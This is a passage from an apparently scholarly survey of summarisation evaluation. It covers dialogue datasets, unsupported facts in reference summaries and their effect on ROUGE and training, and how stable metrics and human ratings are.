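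### DialogSum and recorded conversation

SAMSum is still one of the main datasets for this task. *CADS* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on summarising English dialogue and found only three datasets in wide use: SAMSum, DialogSum and AMI, a set of 137 recorded meetings. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) used SAMSum to compare language models that reason before answering with ones that don't.

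Chen and colleagues created DialogSum because they considered SAMSum's chats too short and too different from spoken conversation. Its 13,460 dialogues cover situations such as business negotiations, shopping and medical matters. The dialogues come from websites for practising English and from listening exams, so most are scripted too, although the paper calls them "real-life".

The instructions for DialogSum are stricter. A summary could be at most 20% as long as the dialogue, and it had to keep important names, use formal language and take an observer's point of view. Writers also had to state important emotions and the speakers' intentions where these were clear. Numbered tags replace speakers' names when the dialogue doesn't reveal them. Other annotators checked each summary twice. They received bonuses for finding bad summaries, and the writers of those summaries were penalized. Every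 test dialogue has three references.

Systems score lower on DialogSum. BART gets a ROUGE-1 of 47.28, compared with 53.12 on SAMSum, and the extractive oracle gets 37.90, compared with 44.60. Chen and colleagues suggest that the task is harder because the dialogues are longer and the summaries are shorter relative to them. The shared tags should make matching easier, so they can't explain the lower scores.

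DialogSum's scripts also lack the hesitations and "uh-huh"s of real speech. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Spoken DialogSum*, had a language model add them, using transcripts of real phone calls as a guide. Another language model rated the rewritten scripts 4.81 out of 5 for sounding natural and the real phone calls 4.25. This is a good reason to be careful with realism checks, including SAMSum's, because a judge may rate an imitation that fits expectations above real conversation.

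Recorded conversations are longer, and summaries of them are harder to collect. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested models on summarising conversations from only one speaker's words. Recordings from the Candor collection were harder for the models than spoken dialogues about specific tasks, and were on average at least ten times as long as the other conversations tested. *Beyond Transcripts* (2026) compares human and machine summaries of recorded conversations, including some that people wrote from the audio, but covers only 13 conversations.

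However, a longer conversation doesn't necessarily lead to more false statements. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 language models from 2025 or earlier on 1,800 conversations. Another model split each summary into separate facts and checked whether the conversation supported them, without using the datasets' references.

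For 25 of the 28 models, the share of supported facts was lowest on everyday dialogues from SAMSum and DialogSum. GPT-5 had 93.1% of its facts supported on these dialogues and 98.2% on meetings. It covered about the same share of the important facts in both, 81.8% and 80.7%, while most of the other models missed far more in meetings.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the false statements to the open-ended, informal style of everyday talk. The checking model may also find mistakes more easily in a short chat than in a long meeting, which would exaggerate the difference. They left out conversations of fewer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). This excluded many SAMSum chats, which average about 94 tokens, so the result applies mainly to the longer ones.

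## Facts in the reference that the source does not contain

Zhou, Li and colleagues tested summaries by checking each fact against the conversation. Many references would fail such a check because they include unsupported content, which means statements, true or false, that the source neither contains nor implies. Examples from earlier sections are the year of Zac Goldsmith's election in an XSum reference and the reporters' names in Gigaword headlines. As on XSum, such content can lower the score of a faithful system, whose summaries have none, and lead systems trained on it to add unsupported facts.

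### How common it is

Tejaswin and colleagues read 200 source-reference pairs from each of the three news datasets and sorted them into six classes. In an "incomplete or irrelevant" pair, the reference breaks off or is unrelated to the source. In an "entity missing" pair, the reference includes a name, date or event that the source lacks, and in an "evidence missing" pair, it relies on some other idea that the source lacks. The other three classes are for sound pairs. An "extractive" reference copies the source's words mostly in order, a "paraphrase" rewords or reorders most of them, and an "inference" requires some reasoning, such as working out that three kidnapped seamen are hostages.

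Two of the researchers labelled every pair independently, and the whole team discussed the pairs on which they differed.

| | Gigaword | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or irrelevant | about 14% | 0% | 1% |
| Entity or evidence missing | about 31% | 18% | about 54% |
| **All flawed pairs** | **44.5%** | **18%** | **about 55%** |
| Extractive | 24.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrase or inference | 31% | 64% | 45% |
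| Initial agreement between the two annotators | 70% | 68% | 73% |

With 200 pairs per dataset, sampling error alone could shift these shares by up to seven points, and the annotators' disagreements add more uncertainty. But CNN/DailyMail clearly has far fewer flawed pairs than the other two datasets.

Some of the Gigaword references are useless. One source reports that the United States beat Uruguay to reach the Rugby World Cup, but its reference is "London testing, please ignore." Tejaswin and colleagues worry that systems may be learning from many such pairs. These pairs are probably less common in the training data, which Rush and colleagues filtered. Many other flaws are minor. For example, a headline that ends with a reporter's name counts as "entity missing" even if everything else in it comes from the source.

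Each pair has only one label, and flaw labels take priority over the others. The table therefore understates how much rewording XSum requires, since most of its "entity missing" pairs would otherwise count as paraphrase or inference.

Maynez and colleagues got a higher figure for XSum. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in the references for 500 test articles, and 76.9% of the references had at least one word that all three marked. Requiring all three to agree should have lowered the figure, so the annotators must have used a stricter standard of support than Tejaswin and colleagues did. If an article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, for example, Maynez and colleagues would count "President Obama" as unsupported, whereas Tejaswin and colleagues would probably call it an inference.

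Estimates for CNN/DailyMail also vary. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, used software to look for names, dates and numbers, and found that about 30% of the references contain at least one that is not in the article. Such software overcounts because it compares spellings. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives, although the word "three" never appears in the article.

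By a similar count, references are less faithful than the summaries they are used to grade. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Srivastava, Bhat and Pedanekar (2023) compared the references with the output of three systems. On CNN/DailyMail, about 11% of the names and numbers in the references were missing from the article, compared with 1.5% for BART and about 5% for the other two systems. On XSum, the figures were 49% for the references and 40% to 45% for the systems. One CNN/DailyMail reference about the footballer Andros Townsend mentions a tweet and a match against Manchester United, neither of which is in the article as printed in the paper.

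SAMSum references should contain little true background information of this kind, because the chats are invented and there are no outside facts about them to add. Wang and colleagues found factual errors in about 17% of the references, but these are more likely to be careless mistakes.

### How scores vary with the type of reference

Tejaswin and colleagues then scored the output of 7 systems on Gigaword, 11 on CNN/DailyMail and 9 on XSum, and averaged the scores for each class of reference. On Gigaword, scores on every metric were lowest for the incomplete and irrelevant references. Scores were higher for references with names missing from the source than for those with missing evidence, probably because the rest of the headline could still match. For the reference "US takes the credit for Israel-Hezbollah ceasefire by Carole Landry", one system wrote "Us claims credit for lebanon ceasefire".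 Four of the output's six words match, which gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.47. Without the byline in the reference, it would be 0.57.

Missing facts lowered scores less on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, where references are longer, so one missing name is a smaller part of each. Among the sound pairs in Gigaword and CNN/DailyMail, extractive references gave the highest scores on every metric, followed by paraphrases and then inferences.

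Tejaswin and colleagues argue that the low scores on harder pairs do not show that the summaries are bad. They point to outputs that read well. They also report that FactCC, a model that checks summaries against the source, rated the CNN/DailyMail outputs as mostly consistent. Their argument is plausible, but one of their own examples weakens it. The source reports that three Malaysian and Indonesian seamen had allegedly been executed, but the system's headline calls them Filipino and Indonesian and drops "allegedly".

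They also compared the metrics with existing human scores for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The judges had split each reference into small units of content and counted how many each system summary conveyed. The metrics agreed with these scores best on extractive references and much less on paraphrases and inferences. The metrics also agreed less with one another on these harder references. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and BERTScore fell from about 0.85 on extractive references to 0.72 on the harder ones.

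If the 100 articles were typical, only about 18 had extractive references, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The human judges also treated the reference as correct, as Tejaswin and colleagues point out. A summary that left out an unsupported fact would lose points with both the judges and ROUGE, so a metric can agree closely with the judges without detecting unsupported content.

### What systems make up

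Maynez and colleagues had the same annotators mark summaries from four systems. They distinguished misstating something in the article, such as calling a mayoral candidate the former mayor, from adding something from outside it. Two of the systems, TranS2S and BertS2S, have the same design, but BertS2S started from a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Misstates the article | Adds to the article | Either | Faithful or true |
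|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 30.01 | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| T-ConvS2S | 30.89 | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 32.28 | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 38.42 | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| Reference | – | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | – |

The systems added unsupported content slightly less often than the journalists did, but most of what the systems added was false. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check the unfaithful system summaries, and judged over 90% of those with additions untrue. Maynez and colleagues presumed the references were true and did not check them.

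A summary passed this test only if all three annotators judged the whole sentence true. A summary with the right election year but the wrong candidate would fail, so the result does not mean that over 90% of the individual additions were false.

ROUGE correlated only weakly with the faithfulness judgments (0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.16 for ROUGE-2), and BERTScore did no better at 0.19. An entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another, reached 0.43 without using the reference. BertS2S scored eight points higher than the pointer-generator on ROUGE-1, but its share of faithful summaries was only two points higher (26.9% against 24.7%).

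Cao and colleagues read 100 Gigaword headlines written by a standard neural network and found that 27 misreported the source. In one source, officials postpone the return of Bosnian Muslim refugees after the UN refugee agency pulls out of a joint scheme. The network wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia". In this headline, the people are postponed instead of their return, and the agency leaves the country instead of the scheme. The reference is "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed", so four words match and the F1 is 0.57, far above the network's average of 0.34. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise notes that a summary can contain a lot of unsupported content and still have a high ROUGE score.

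To reduce such mistakes, Cao and colleagues used grammar software to extract short statements of who did what from each source sentence, such as "repatriation was postponed friday". Their new network reads both the sentence and these statements. This cut the number of false headlines from 27 to 6 and raised ROUGE-1 from 34.23 to 37.27. The researchers themselves judged which headlines were false, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

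The higher ROUGE score may have little to do with accuracy. About 17% of the words in the extracted statements appear in the headline, compared with 12% of the words in the full sentence, so the statements also help the network choose words. Still, the result shows that a system can become more faithful without losing ROUGE when its mistakes come from misreading the source. Faithfulness and ROUGE conflict when the reference contains something the source doesn't.

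### When guessing pays

Suppose a reference has 20 words, four of which state facts that are not in the source. A faithful system writes a summary containing only the other 16 words. Another system writes the same 16 words and guesses the remaining four. The table shows both systems' ROUGE-1 scores.

| Summary | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, 16 words | 16 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
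| Four guesses, none right | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Four guesses, one right | 17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Four guesses, two right | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Four guesses, all right | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Where a test reports recall without a tight length limit, guessing cannot lower a system's score. F1 rises if at least two of the four guesses are right. The break-even point is 44% of guesses right, half of the faithful summary's F1, by the same rule that applied to padding on Gigaword.

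Real summaries match the reference much less closely, so less certain guesses can still raise the score. BART's ROUGE-1 on XSum is about 45. At that level, a guessed word raises F1 on average if it has more than about a 23% chance of being right.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give figures that help estimate roughly how often a guessed name matches the reference. They trained BART on XSum pairs whose references contain names missing from the article, then used a classifier to predict which of the missing names it produced on the test set were true. The reference contained 50.5% of the names classified as true and 12.7% of those classified as false. In a separate hand-labelled sample, about half of the names that BART added were true. Together these figures suggest that around a third of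 guesses match the reference, which is enough for guessing to raise a model's score. This is approximate because the classifier results and the hand-labelled sample come from differently trained models, and because a name can have several words.

ROUGE also has no special penalty for a false guess. *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* (Dong, Wieting and Verga, 2022) gives an example in which a system placed a fire in Oxfordshire when it was in Cambridgeshire. The wrong county lowers the score exactly as much as any harmless word that isn't in the reference. A fact from the article, used in place of the guess, would lower the score just as much if the reference didn't include it, and it might well be less likely to match than a good guess.

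### Effects on training and on scoring

Unsupported content in the training references changes what a system writes, while unsupported content in the test references changes the system's score, so cleaning one set does not fix the other.

Cao, Dong and Cheung tested the effect on training by splitting XSum's training pairs into two groups. In about 50,000 pairs, every name in the reference also appears in the article, and in the other 150,000, at least one does not. They trained BART on different mixtures of the two groups, keeping the total at 50,000 pairs. As the share from the second group rose, the names in BART's summaries became less accurate, but its ROUGE-1 on the ordinary test set went up. The same happened with PEGASUS, another pre-trained model.

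Systems can memorise some of these names from the training articles. Cao, Dong and Cheung trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail, then used each to estimate how likely the added names were. Many of the true names got a high probability only from the model trained on XSum. These names appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training articles and 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN/DailyMail ones. XSum's random split probably makes this memorisation easier, because it can put articles about the same story in both the training and test sets.

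The same kind of memory can also cause errors. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a PEGASUS summary of an article about evacuating Americans. The summary mentions Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent who appears in other training articles about Yemen but not in this one.

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues' experiments let us separate the two effects. Their system, FROST, first lists the names, dates and numbers to include, so they can delete any that aren't in the article before FROST writes the summary. They also trained systems on only the 62,700 XSum pairs, out of 204,000, whose references contain no names, dates or numbers missing from the article.

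They divided the test set in the same way and had people rate summaries of 50 articles from each part. Each cell in the table gives ROUGE-1, then the ratings for faithfulness and overall quality, both from 1 to 5.

| System | References without new names (3,500) | References with new names (7,800) |
|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, trained on all pairs | 44.67 / 4.20 / 4.09 | 48.85 / 3.15 / 2.93 |
| PEGASUS, trained on filtered pairs | 44.10 / 4.39 / 4.14 | 44.72 / 3.37 / 3.09 |
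| FROST, trained on all pairs | 45.08 / 4.13 / 4.11 | 49.02 / 3.31 / 2.81 |
| The same, with new names deleted | 44.97 / 4.09 / 4.09 | 44.93 / 3.53 / 3.13 |
| FROST, trained on filtered pairs, with new names deleted | 44.56 / 4.41 / 4.18 | 42.93 / 3.85 / 3.46 |

The first two FROST rows come from the same trained system, so they show the effect on scoring. Deleting names that were not in the source hardly changed ROUGE-1 when the references had no such names, but lowered it by four points when they did. People rated those lower-scoring summaries as more faithful and better overall.

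The PEGASUS rows show that when the model was trained on the filtered data, less than a third of the original, its score fell by only 0.6 points on references without new names. It fell by 4.1 points on the others, although the model's faithfulness rating rose. So most of the apparent loss from filtering comes from testing on references that still contain new names.

For references with new names, ranking the systems by ROUGE gives nearly the reverse of their order by human ratings of overall quality. The FROST version with the highest ROUGE-1 has the lowest overall rating, and the version with the lowest ROUGE-1 has the highest rating. The ratings cover only 50 articles, while the ROUGE scores cover thousands. For references without new names, none of the differences in human ratings are statistically significant.

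Systems trained on all the pairs score about four points higher on the references they could not have written from the article alone than on the rest. This advantage almost disappears for PEGASUS when it is trained on the filtered pairs. These references may be more formulaic, but systems trained on all the pairs have probably also learned which names and details BBC journalists tend to add.

### Filtering and repair

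Filtering the training data is simple and appears to help on several datasets. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* reports that, after filtering, a larger share of the names in summaries also appeared in the source, with the largest gains on XSum and a collection of scientific papers.

But filters based on names discard a lot of usable data and still miss some problems. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 18 ways to write "United States of America", so a reference can fail the filter because it uses a different one from the source. A reference can also pass the filter while making an unsupported claim that contains no name. Even systems trained on filtered data still invent names. One article about a player signing for the football club Walsall gave only his surname, Leahy. His first name is Luke, but these systems called him Declan,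 Paddy and Conor.

Filtering out test pairs whose references contain unsupported facts would remove the penalty for faithful summaries. But on XSum this would leave about 3,500 of 11,300 pairs, and the scores would not be comparable with published ones. The remaining articles might also differ from those removed. For instance, they might mention fewer people whose full names appear only in the opening sentence.

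Other methods keep all the data but change how the system learns from it. Cao, Dong and Cheung used their classifier to label every name in the training references and penalised BART for producing those labelled false. They compared this with loss truncation, which drops the training examples that the system predicts least well.

| Training method | ROUGE-1 | Names not in the article | Names the classifier considers true |
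|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.1 | 42.0% | 82.8% |
| Loss truncation, mild | 44.1 | 41.3% | 83.9% |
| Loss truncation, strong | 42.7 | 40.6% | 84.1% |
| Penalty for false names, mild | 44.6 | 37.2% | 90.1% |
| Penalty for false names, strong | 43.0 | 32.8% | 92.5% |

The mild penalty seems worthwhile, since it reduces false names and lowers ROUGE-1 by only half a point. But the last column overstates the improvement, because the same classifier was used to train the system and to grade it. Scores on a separate check of whether the article supports the grammatical relations in each summary rose more modestly, from 34.6 to 37.3 with the mild penalty and to 40.8 with the strong one.

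A system can also generate several summaries and keep the most faithful one. Maynez and colleagues used their entailment model to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for BertS2S alone to 31.5%, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.42 to 35.93. After further training on the human annotations, the model chose summaries that were about as faithful (31.7%), and ROUGE-1 fell less, to 37.31. Some of the loss was unavoidable because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores than BertS2S.

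Maynez and colleagues warn against replacing ROUGE with entailment, because a system could get a perfect entailment score by copying the article's first sentence. They recommend using the two together. On XSum the two scores can still conflict, since including a fact that is in the reference but not in the article can raise ROUGE and lower the entailment score.

Repairing a finished summary can introduce new errors. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* presents a method that replaces unsupported names with names from the source. If the source has no correct replacement, the method may insert a name from the source in the wrong role. The summary then misreports what that person did, and name-matching software has a harder time catching the error because every name appears in the source.

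### Additions that are true

Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may include facts missing from the source if they are true and improve the summary, since people naturally use what they know when they summarise. A sports report, for instance, benefits from a writer who understands the game. They also acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on whether a summary must keep strictly to its source.

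Cao, Dong and Cheung measured how many of the details that summaries add to their sources are true. They and three graduate students checked all 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART wrote for XSum articles, looking them up online where necessary.

| Status | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% | Edinburgh Zoo, named in an article about its panda |
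| Not in the article, but true | 15.5% | "Cardiff" for the location of a park where someone found a chameleon |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to verify | 14.8% | "Waverley" as the name of the café in the 2014 Sydney siege |
| In the article, but misused | 1.9% | "Swansea" for the site of a power station, when it was a victim's home town |

About half of BART's additions were therefore true, a much higher share than Maynez and colleagues' figures suggest. BART is a stronger model than the ones they tested, but the methods also differ. Cao, Dong and Cheung judged each name separately, so a name could count as true even if something else in the sentence was wrong.

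Some of these additions would help a reader. One article gives only the name "Mr Juncker", while BART's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. A strictly faithful summary would leave some readers wondering who he was.

Dong and colleagues go further and argue that much of the unsupported content in references is recoverable knowledge, not noise. They found that 59.9% of the place names in XSum references don't appear in the article. They searched Wikidata for every name in the article and collected the facts directly linked to each one. Those facts included nearly a third of the missing place names. For example, the article about the fire mentions the village of Wimblington, which Wikidata places in Cambridgeshire.

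This shows that the information exists, but not that a system can pick it out. XSum articles had an average of 790 linked facts about places alone. When Dong and colleagues added such facts to the end of each article, ROUGE-1 rose from 43.67 to 44.83. Adding random words instead raised it to 44.40, so most of the gain did not come from the facts.

A second method worked better. It blanks out the names in a finished summary and has another model fill them in using stored facts. In the fire example, it correctly changed Oxfordshire to Cambridgeshire. On XSum, it raised the share of names that matched the reference from 66.3% to 70.6%. On CNN/DailyMail articles whose references mention a place not in the article, the share fell from 66.9% to 66.7%.

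Stored facts can also be wrong for the time when an article was written. Dong and colleagues point out that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as US president when they did their work, but someone else held the office when journalists wrote the articles in these datasets. A system that relied on the current entry could name the wrong president in its summary of an old article.

Even a true addition can lower a summary's ROUGE score, because a system that correctly explains who someone is will lose points whenever the journalist chose a different detail. The reference contained only about half of the added names that Cao, Dong and Cheung's classifier labeled true.

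## How scores and metrics change when someone else writes the reference

A competent writer could choose different details than a journalist did, but CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Gigaword and SAMSum each store only one reference per source. A reference by a different writer would have given every system a different score. That would matter little if the systems kept the same order and that order matched readers' opinions of the summaries. Researchers have tested whether both conditions hold.

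### How far readers agree on what matters

Kryściński and colleagues had five people summarise each of 100 news texts, which averaged about 17 sentences, and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. In one version of the task, the writers covered whatever they considered most important. In the other, their summaries had to answer three questions about the text supplied by a separate group of workers. The table shows the average number of sentences per text that the writers agreed on.

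| People who highlighted the sentence | Free choice | With three questions |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| At least four | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| At least three | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| At least two | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| At least one | 5.41 | 4.52 |

The first column adds up to about eight highlights per text, or 1.6 per person. If people had picked that many sentences at random, three or more would have agreed on about 0.13 sentences per text. They actually agreed on 0.63, so they shared some sense of what mattered. But more than two-thirds of the highlighted sentences had only one vote. The questions more than doubled the number of sentences that a majority chose.

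Kryściński and colleagues conclude that an article with one reference and no further instructions leaves the task too ambiguous.

One of their articles is about a failed auction of the glowing letters that once hung over Yankee Stadium. Two writers summarized it by answering the same questions: when the auction took place, who owns the letters and when they went up. Their summaries score 47 on ROUGE-1 against each other. A third writer, who was given no questions, also mentioned the owner's surprise and some other items on sale. That summary scores 45 with the first writer's version as the reference and 33 with the second writer's.

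### Swapping the references

A 12-point difference on one article may cancel out over a whole test set. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *References Matter*, using three collections with several human summaries per text. The first, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), combines the original CNN/DailyMail highlights with ten more summaries by crowd workers.

| Collection | Texts | References per text | Systems ranked |
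|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 CNN/DailyMail articles | 11 | 16 from 2017–2019 and 4 large language models |
| GUMSum | 48 texts in 12 genres | 5 | 4 large language models |
| DUC-2004 | 489 news articles | 4 for most | 4 large language models |

They first scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same text. On SummEval, the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of an article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, compared with less than 20 for the systems' summaries. The human summaries averaged only 28.5 on ROUGE-L, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor summary.

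For the main test, they drew one reference at random for each text, ranked the systems by average score, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, this is:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they agree on only half of the pairs.

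On SummEval, ROUGE rankings based on different references agreed only weakly to moderately, and some pairs of rankings had a negative tau. The same was true of BLEU, an overlap measure from machine translation. Rankings were more stable with BERTScore, METEOR and BLEURT, a language model trained on human ratings. BLEURT and METEOR were also fairly stable on GUMSum, but BERTScore was not. On DUC-2004, every metric had an average tau above 0.7.

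The experiment probably exaggerates how unstable published CNN/DailyMail rankings are, because it uses only 100 articles. The effects of individual references average out much better over the 11,490 articles of the full test set. Rankings may have been steadier on DUC-2004 partly because it has almost five times as many texts as the experiment's CNN/DailyMail sample, although Casola and colleagues suspect that its very short summaries are the cause.

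The GUMSum results are the least certain. Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

A stable metric also isn't necessarily a good one. A program that ranked systems by the length of their summaries would ignore the references, so its ranking would never change. Casola and colleagues recommend metrics based on language models for datasets with a single reference, and METEOR where cost matters, but they found that few metrics were both stable and in reasonable agreement with human judgments.

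### Scoring against several references

With several references, a program usually computes ROUGE against each one and keeps either the highest score or the average. For a system summary S and references R₁ to Rₖ:

maximum = the highest of ROUGE(S, R₁), …, ROUGE(S, Rₖ)

average = [ROUGE(S, R₁) + … + ROUGE(S, Rₖ)] ÷ k

The third summary of the Yankee Stadium article scores 45 by the first rule and 39 by the second when the first two writers' versions are the references.

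Taking the maximum score across references allows for a text having several good summaries, since a system has to resemble only one of them. "Smugglers profit from desperate migrants" scored zero against CNN's highlight, but would score well if any other reference writer had worded it that way. Adding a reference can raise the maximum but never lower it, so scores based on four references are not comparable with scores based on eleven.

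The average favours content and wording that most of the writers used. A summary that closely follows one writer's unusual selection gets a middling score. In the Pyramid method, human judges apply a similar idea to facts. They break the references into short statements and give more weight to those that appear in more references.

Casola and colleagues found that rankings generally became more stable as they added references. When they took the maximum score across references, ROUGE needed five to ten references on SummEval to match BERTScore's stability with one. Averaging the scores gave more stable rankings, probably because the maximum depends on a single reference for each summary. With more than three references, averaged ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore. Part of the increase in stability comes from the sampling method, though, because any two sets of ten references drawn from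 the same eleven share at least nine.

Adding references makes a score depend less on whether a system happens to match one writer's words and choice of facts. It can also reduce the effect of bylines, stray links and facts from outside the source, provided the new writers work only from the source. But if only the highest score across references counts, a system that guesses the outside facts in a BBC journalist's summary can still be scored against that summary.

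ROUGE cannot detect a false statement, even with more references. In the SAMSum chat about flowers, almost any sensible reference would contain "Paul", "red" and "roses", so the false summary that Paul and Cindy don't like red roses would still match on those words.

Cost is the other obstacle. Ten extra references for every article in the CNN/DailyMail test set would mean commissioning 114,900 summaries.

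### Testing a metric against people's ratings

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same summaries, a procedure called meta-evaluation. The answer depends on what they compare. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, set out the two usual calculations, for J systems that have each summarised n texts:

system-level correlation = the correlation between the J systems' average metric scores and their J average human scores

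summary-level correlation = the correlation between metric and human scores for the J summaries of one text, averaged over the n texts

The first shows whether a metric can rank systems, which is the purpose of a results table. The second shows whether it can pick the best of several summaries of the same article, which matters when a program uses the metric to choose among its own drafts.

A metric can do well at the summary level and badly at the system level. Bhandari and colleagues tested MoverScore, which measures how far apart two texts are in meaning, on 11 extractive systems and found a summary-level correlation of 0.74 and a system-level correlation of 0.05. Perhaps the systems were so similar in average quality that small differences decided their ranking, even though their summaries of a particular article could differ a lot.

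In one of the best-known meta-evaluations, Fabbri and colleagues had three experts and five crowd workers rate summaries of the 100 SummEval articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Coherence is how well the sentences form an organised whole, and fluency is the quality of the individual sentences. Consistency means the article supports the summary's statements, and relevance means the summary contains the important content and little else.

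The table shows system-level Kendall correlations with the experts' ratings, using all 11 references except in the last two rows, which use none. CHRF counts matching runs of characters instead of words.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
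| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| CHRF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Density (copying from the article) | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, count 17 systems in this data, which form 136 pairs. For relevance, ROUGE-1's 0.41 means it put 96 pairs in the same order as the experts and 40 in the opposite order. For coherence, ROUGE-L put 73 pairs in the same order as the experts and 63 in the opposite order, which is little better than chance.

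Density predicts consistency better than any of the three ROUGE measures in the table, although it measures only copying. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that overlap metrics did well on consistency because most of the systems reworded very little. Copied sentences are usually true to the article, and they tend to match highlights that reuse its wording. If so, ROUGE should predict consistency much less well on XSum, where systems reword more and add facts.

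Small differences in the table mean little. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's correlation on SummEval.

BERTScore's results are weak even though it can match synonyms. In *Methods for Text Summarization Evaluation*, Deutsch (2022) found that both ROUGE and BERTScore scores come mostly from matches between nouns and very common words. Matches between whole statements, such as a verb with its subject and object, contribute little. Both metrics therefore largely measure whether two texts are about the same things.

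The choice of raters also matters, since the crowd workers' ratings in SummEval had almost no correlation with the experts'. One summary ended a sentence with "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and marked it down for consistency, although its facts were correct. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.41 at first (on a scale where 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

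This may explain why two studies disagree about whether extra references bring ROUGE closer to human opinion. Kryściński and colleagues used ratings from ordinary English speakers and found no improvement. Across 13 systems, ROUGE-1's rank correlation with relevance was 0.29 with one reference and 0.28 with ten, and for extractive systems alone the correlation fell slightly. Casola and colleagues used the same kind of crowd-written references but SummEval's expert ratings, and found that summary-level correlations rose steadily as they added references.

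### Ratings that depend on the reference

Bhandari and colleagues broke the highlights of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles into short facts, about ten per article, and had crowd workers check which facts appeared in summaries written by 25 systems. One reference about a football match yields 13 facts, such as "Bayern Munich won 6-1" and "Thomas Muller led the celebrations using a megaphone". BART's summary conveyed seven of them, for a score of 7/13, or 0.54.

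This method gives full credit to a paraphrase but, like ROUGE, gives none to an important fact that the highlights omit. That is probably one reason ROUGE agrees better with these scores than with SummEval's relevance ratings, which were made by judges who had the article. Deutsch and colleagues report system-level correlations of 0.73 with these scores and 0.45 with the relevance ratings.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, found almost no correlation between human scores for how much of the reference a summary conveyed and ratings that people gave without a reference. A metric could therefore agree closely with one set of ratings and hardly at all with the other, even on the same summaries. SummEval's experts rated the reference highlights themselves 3.77 for relevance, lower than the 4.14 they gave the article's first three sentences.

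### Evidence from outside CNN/DailyMail

ROUGE appeared in 79% of the recent conference papers on summarisation that Casola and colleagues surveyed. But two of the main sources of evidence about how well it works on modern systems, SummEval and the collection by Bhandari and colleagues, contain only CNN/DailyMail articles. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) had to collect new human scores for 100 XSum articles to test metrics on short, abstractive summaries. Liu and colleagues later added 500 XSum articles and 500 SAMSum chats. None of these projects covers Gigaword.

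Bhandari and colleagues had already found that results about metrics don't always carry over from one dataset to another. Earlier metrics research had relied on the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), whose 2008 and 2009 data consist of summaries that each cover several articles. In their comparison, MoverScore and a measure of how word pairs are distributed agreed best with human judgments on the TAC data. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 agreed best overall, and the other two did poorly, especially on extractive systems. They conclude that no metric is best on every dataset and recommend choosing one for each.

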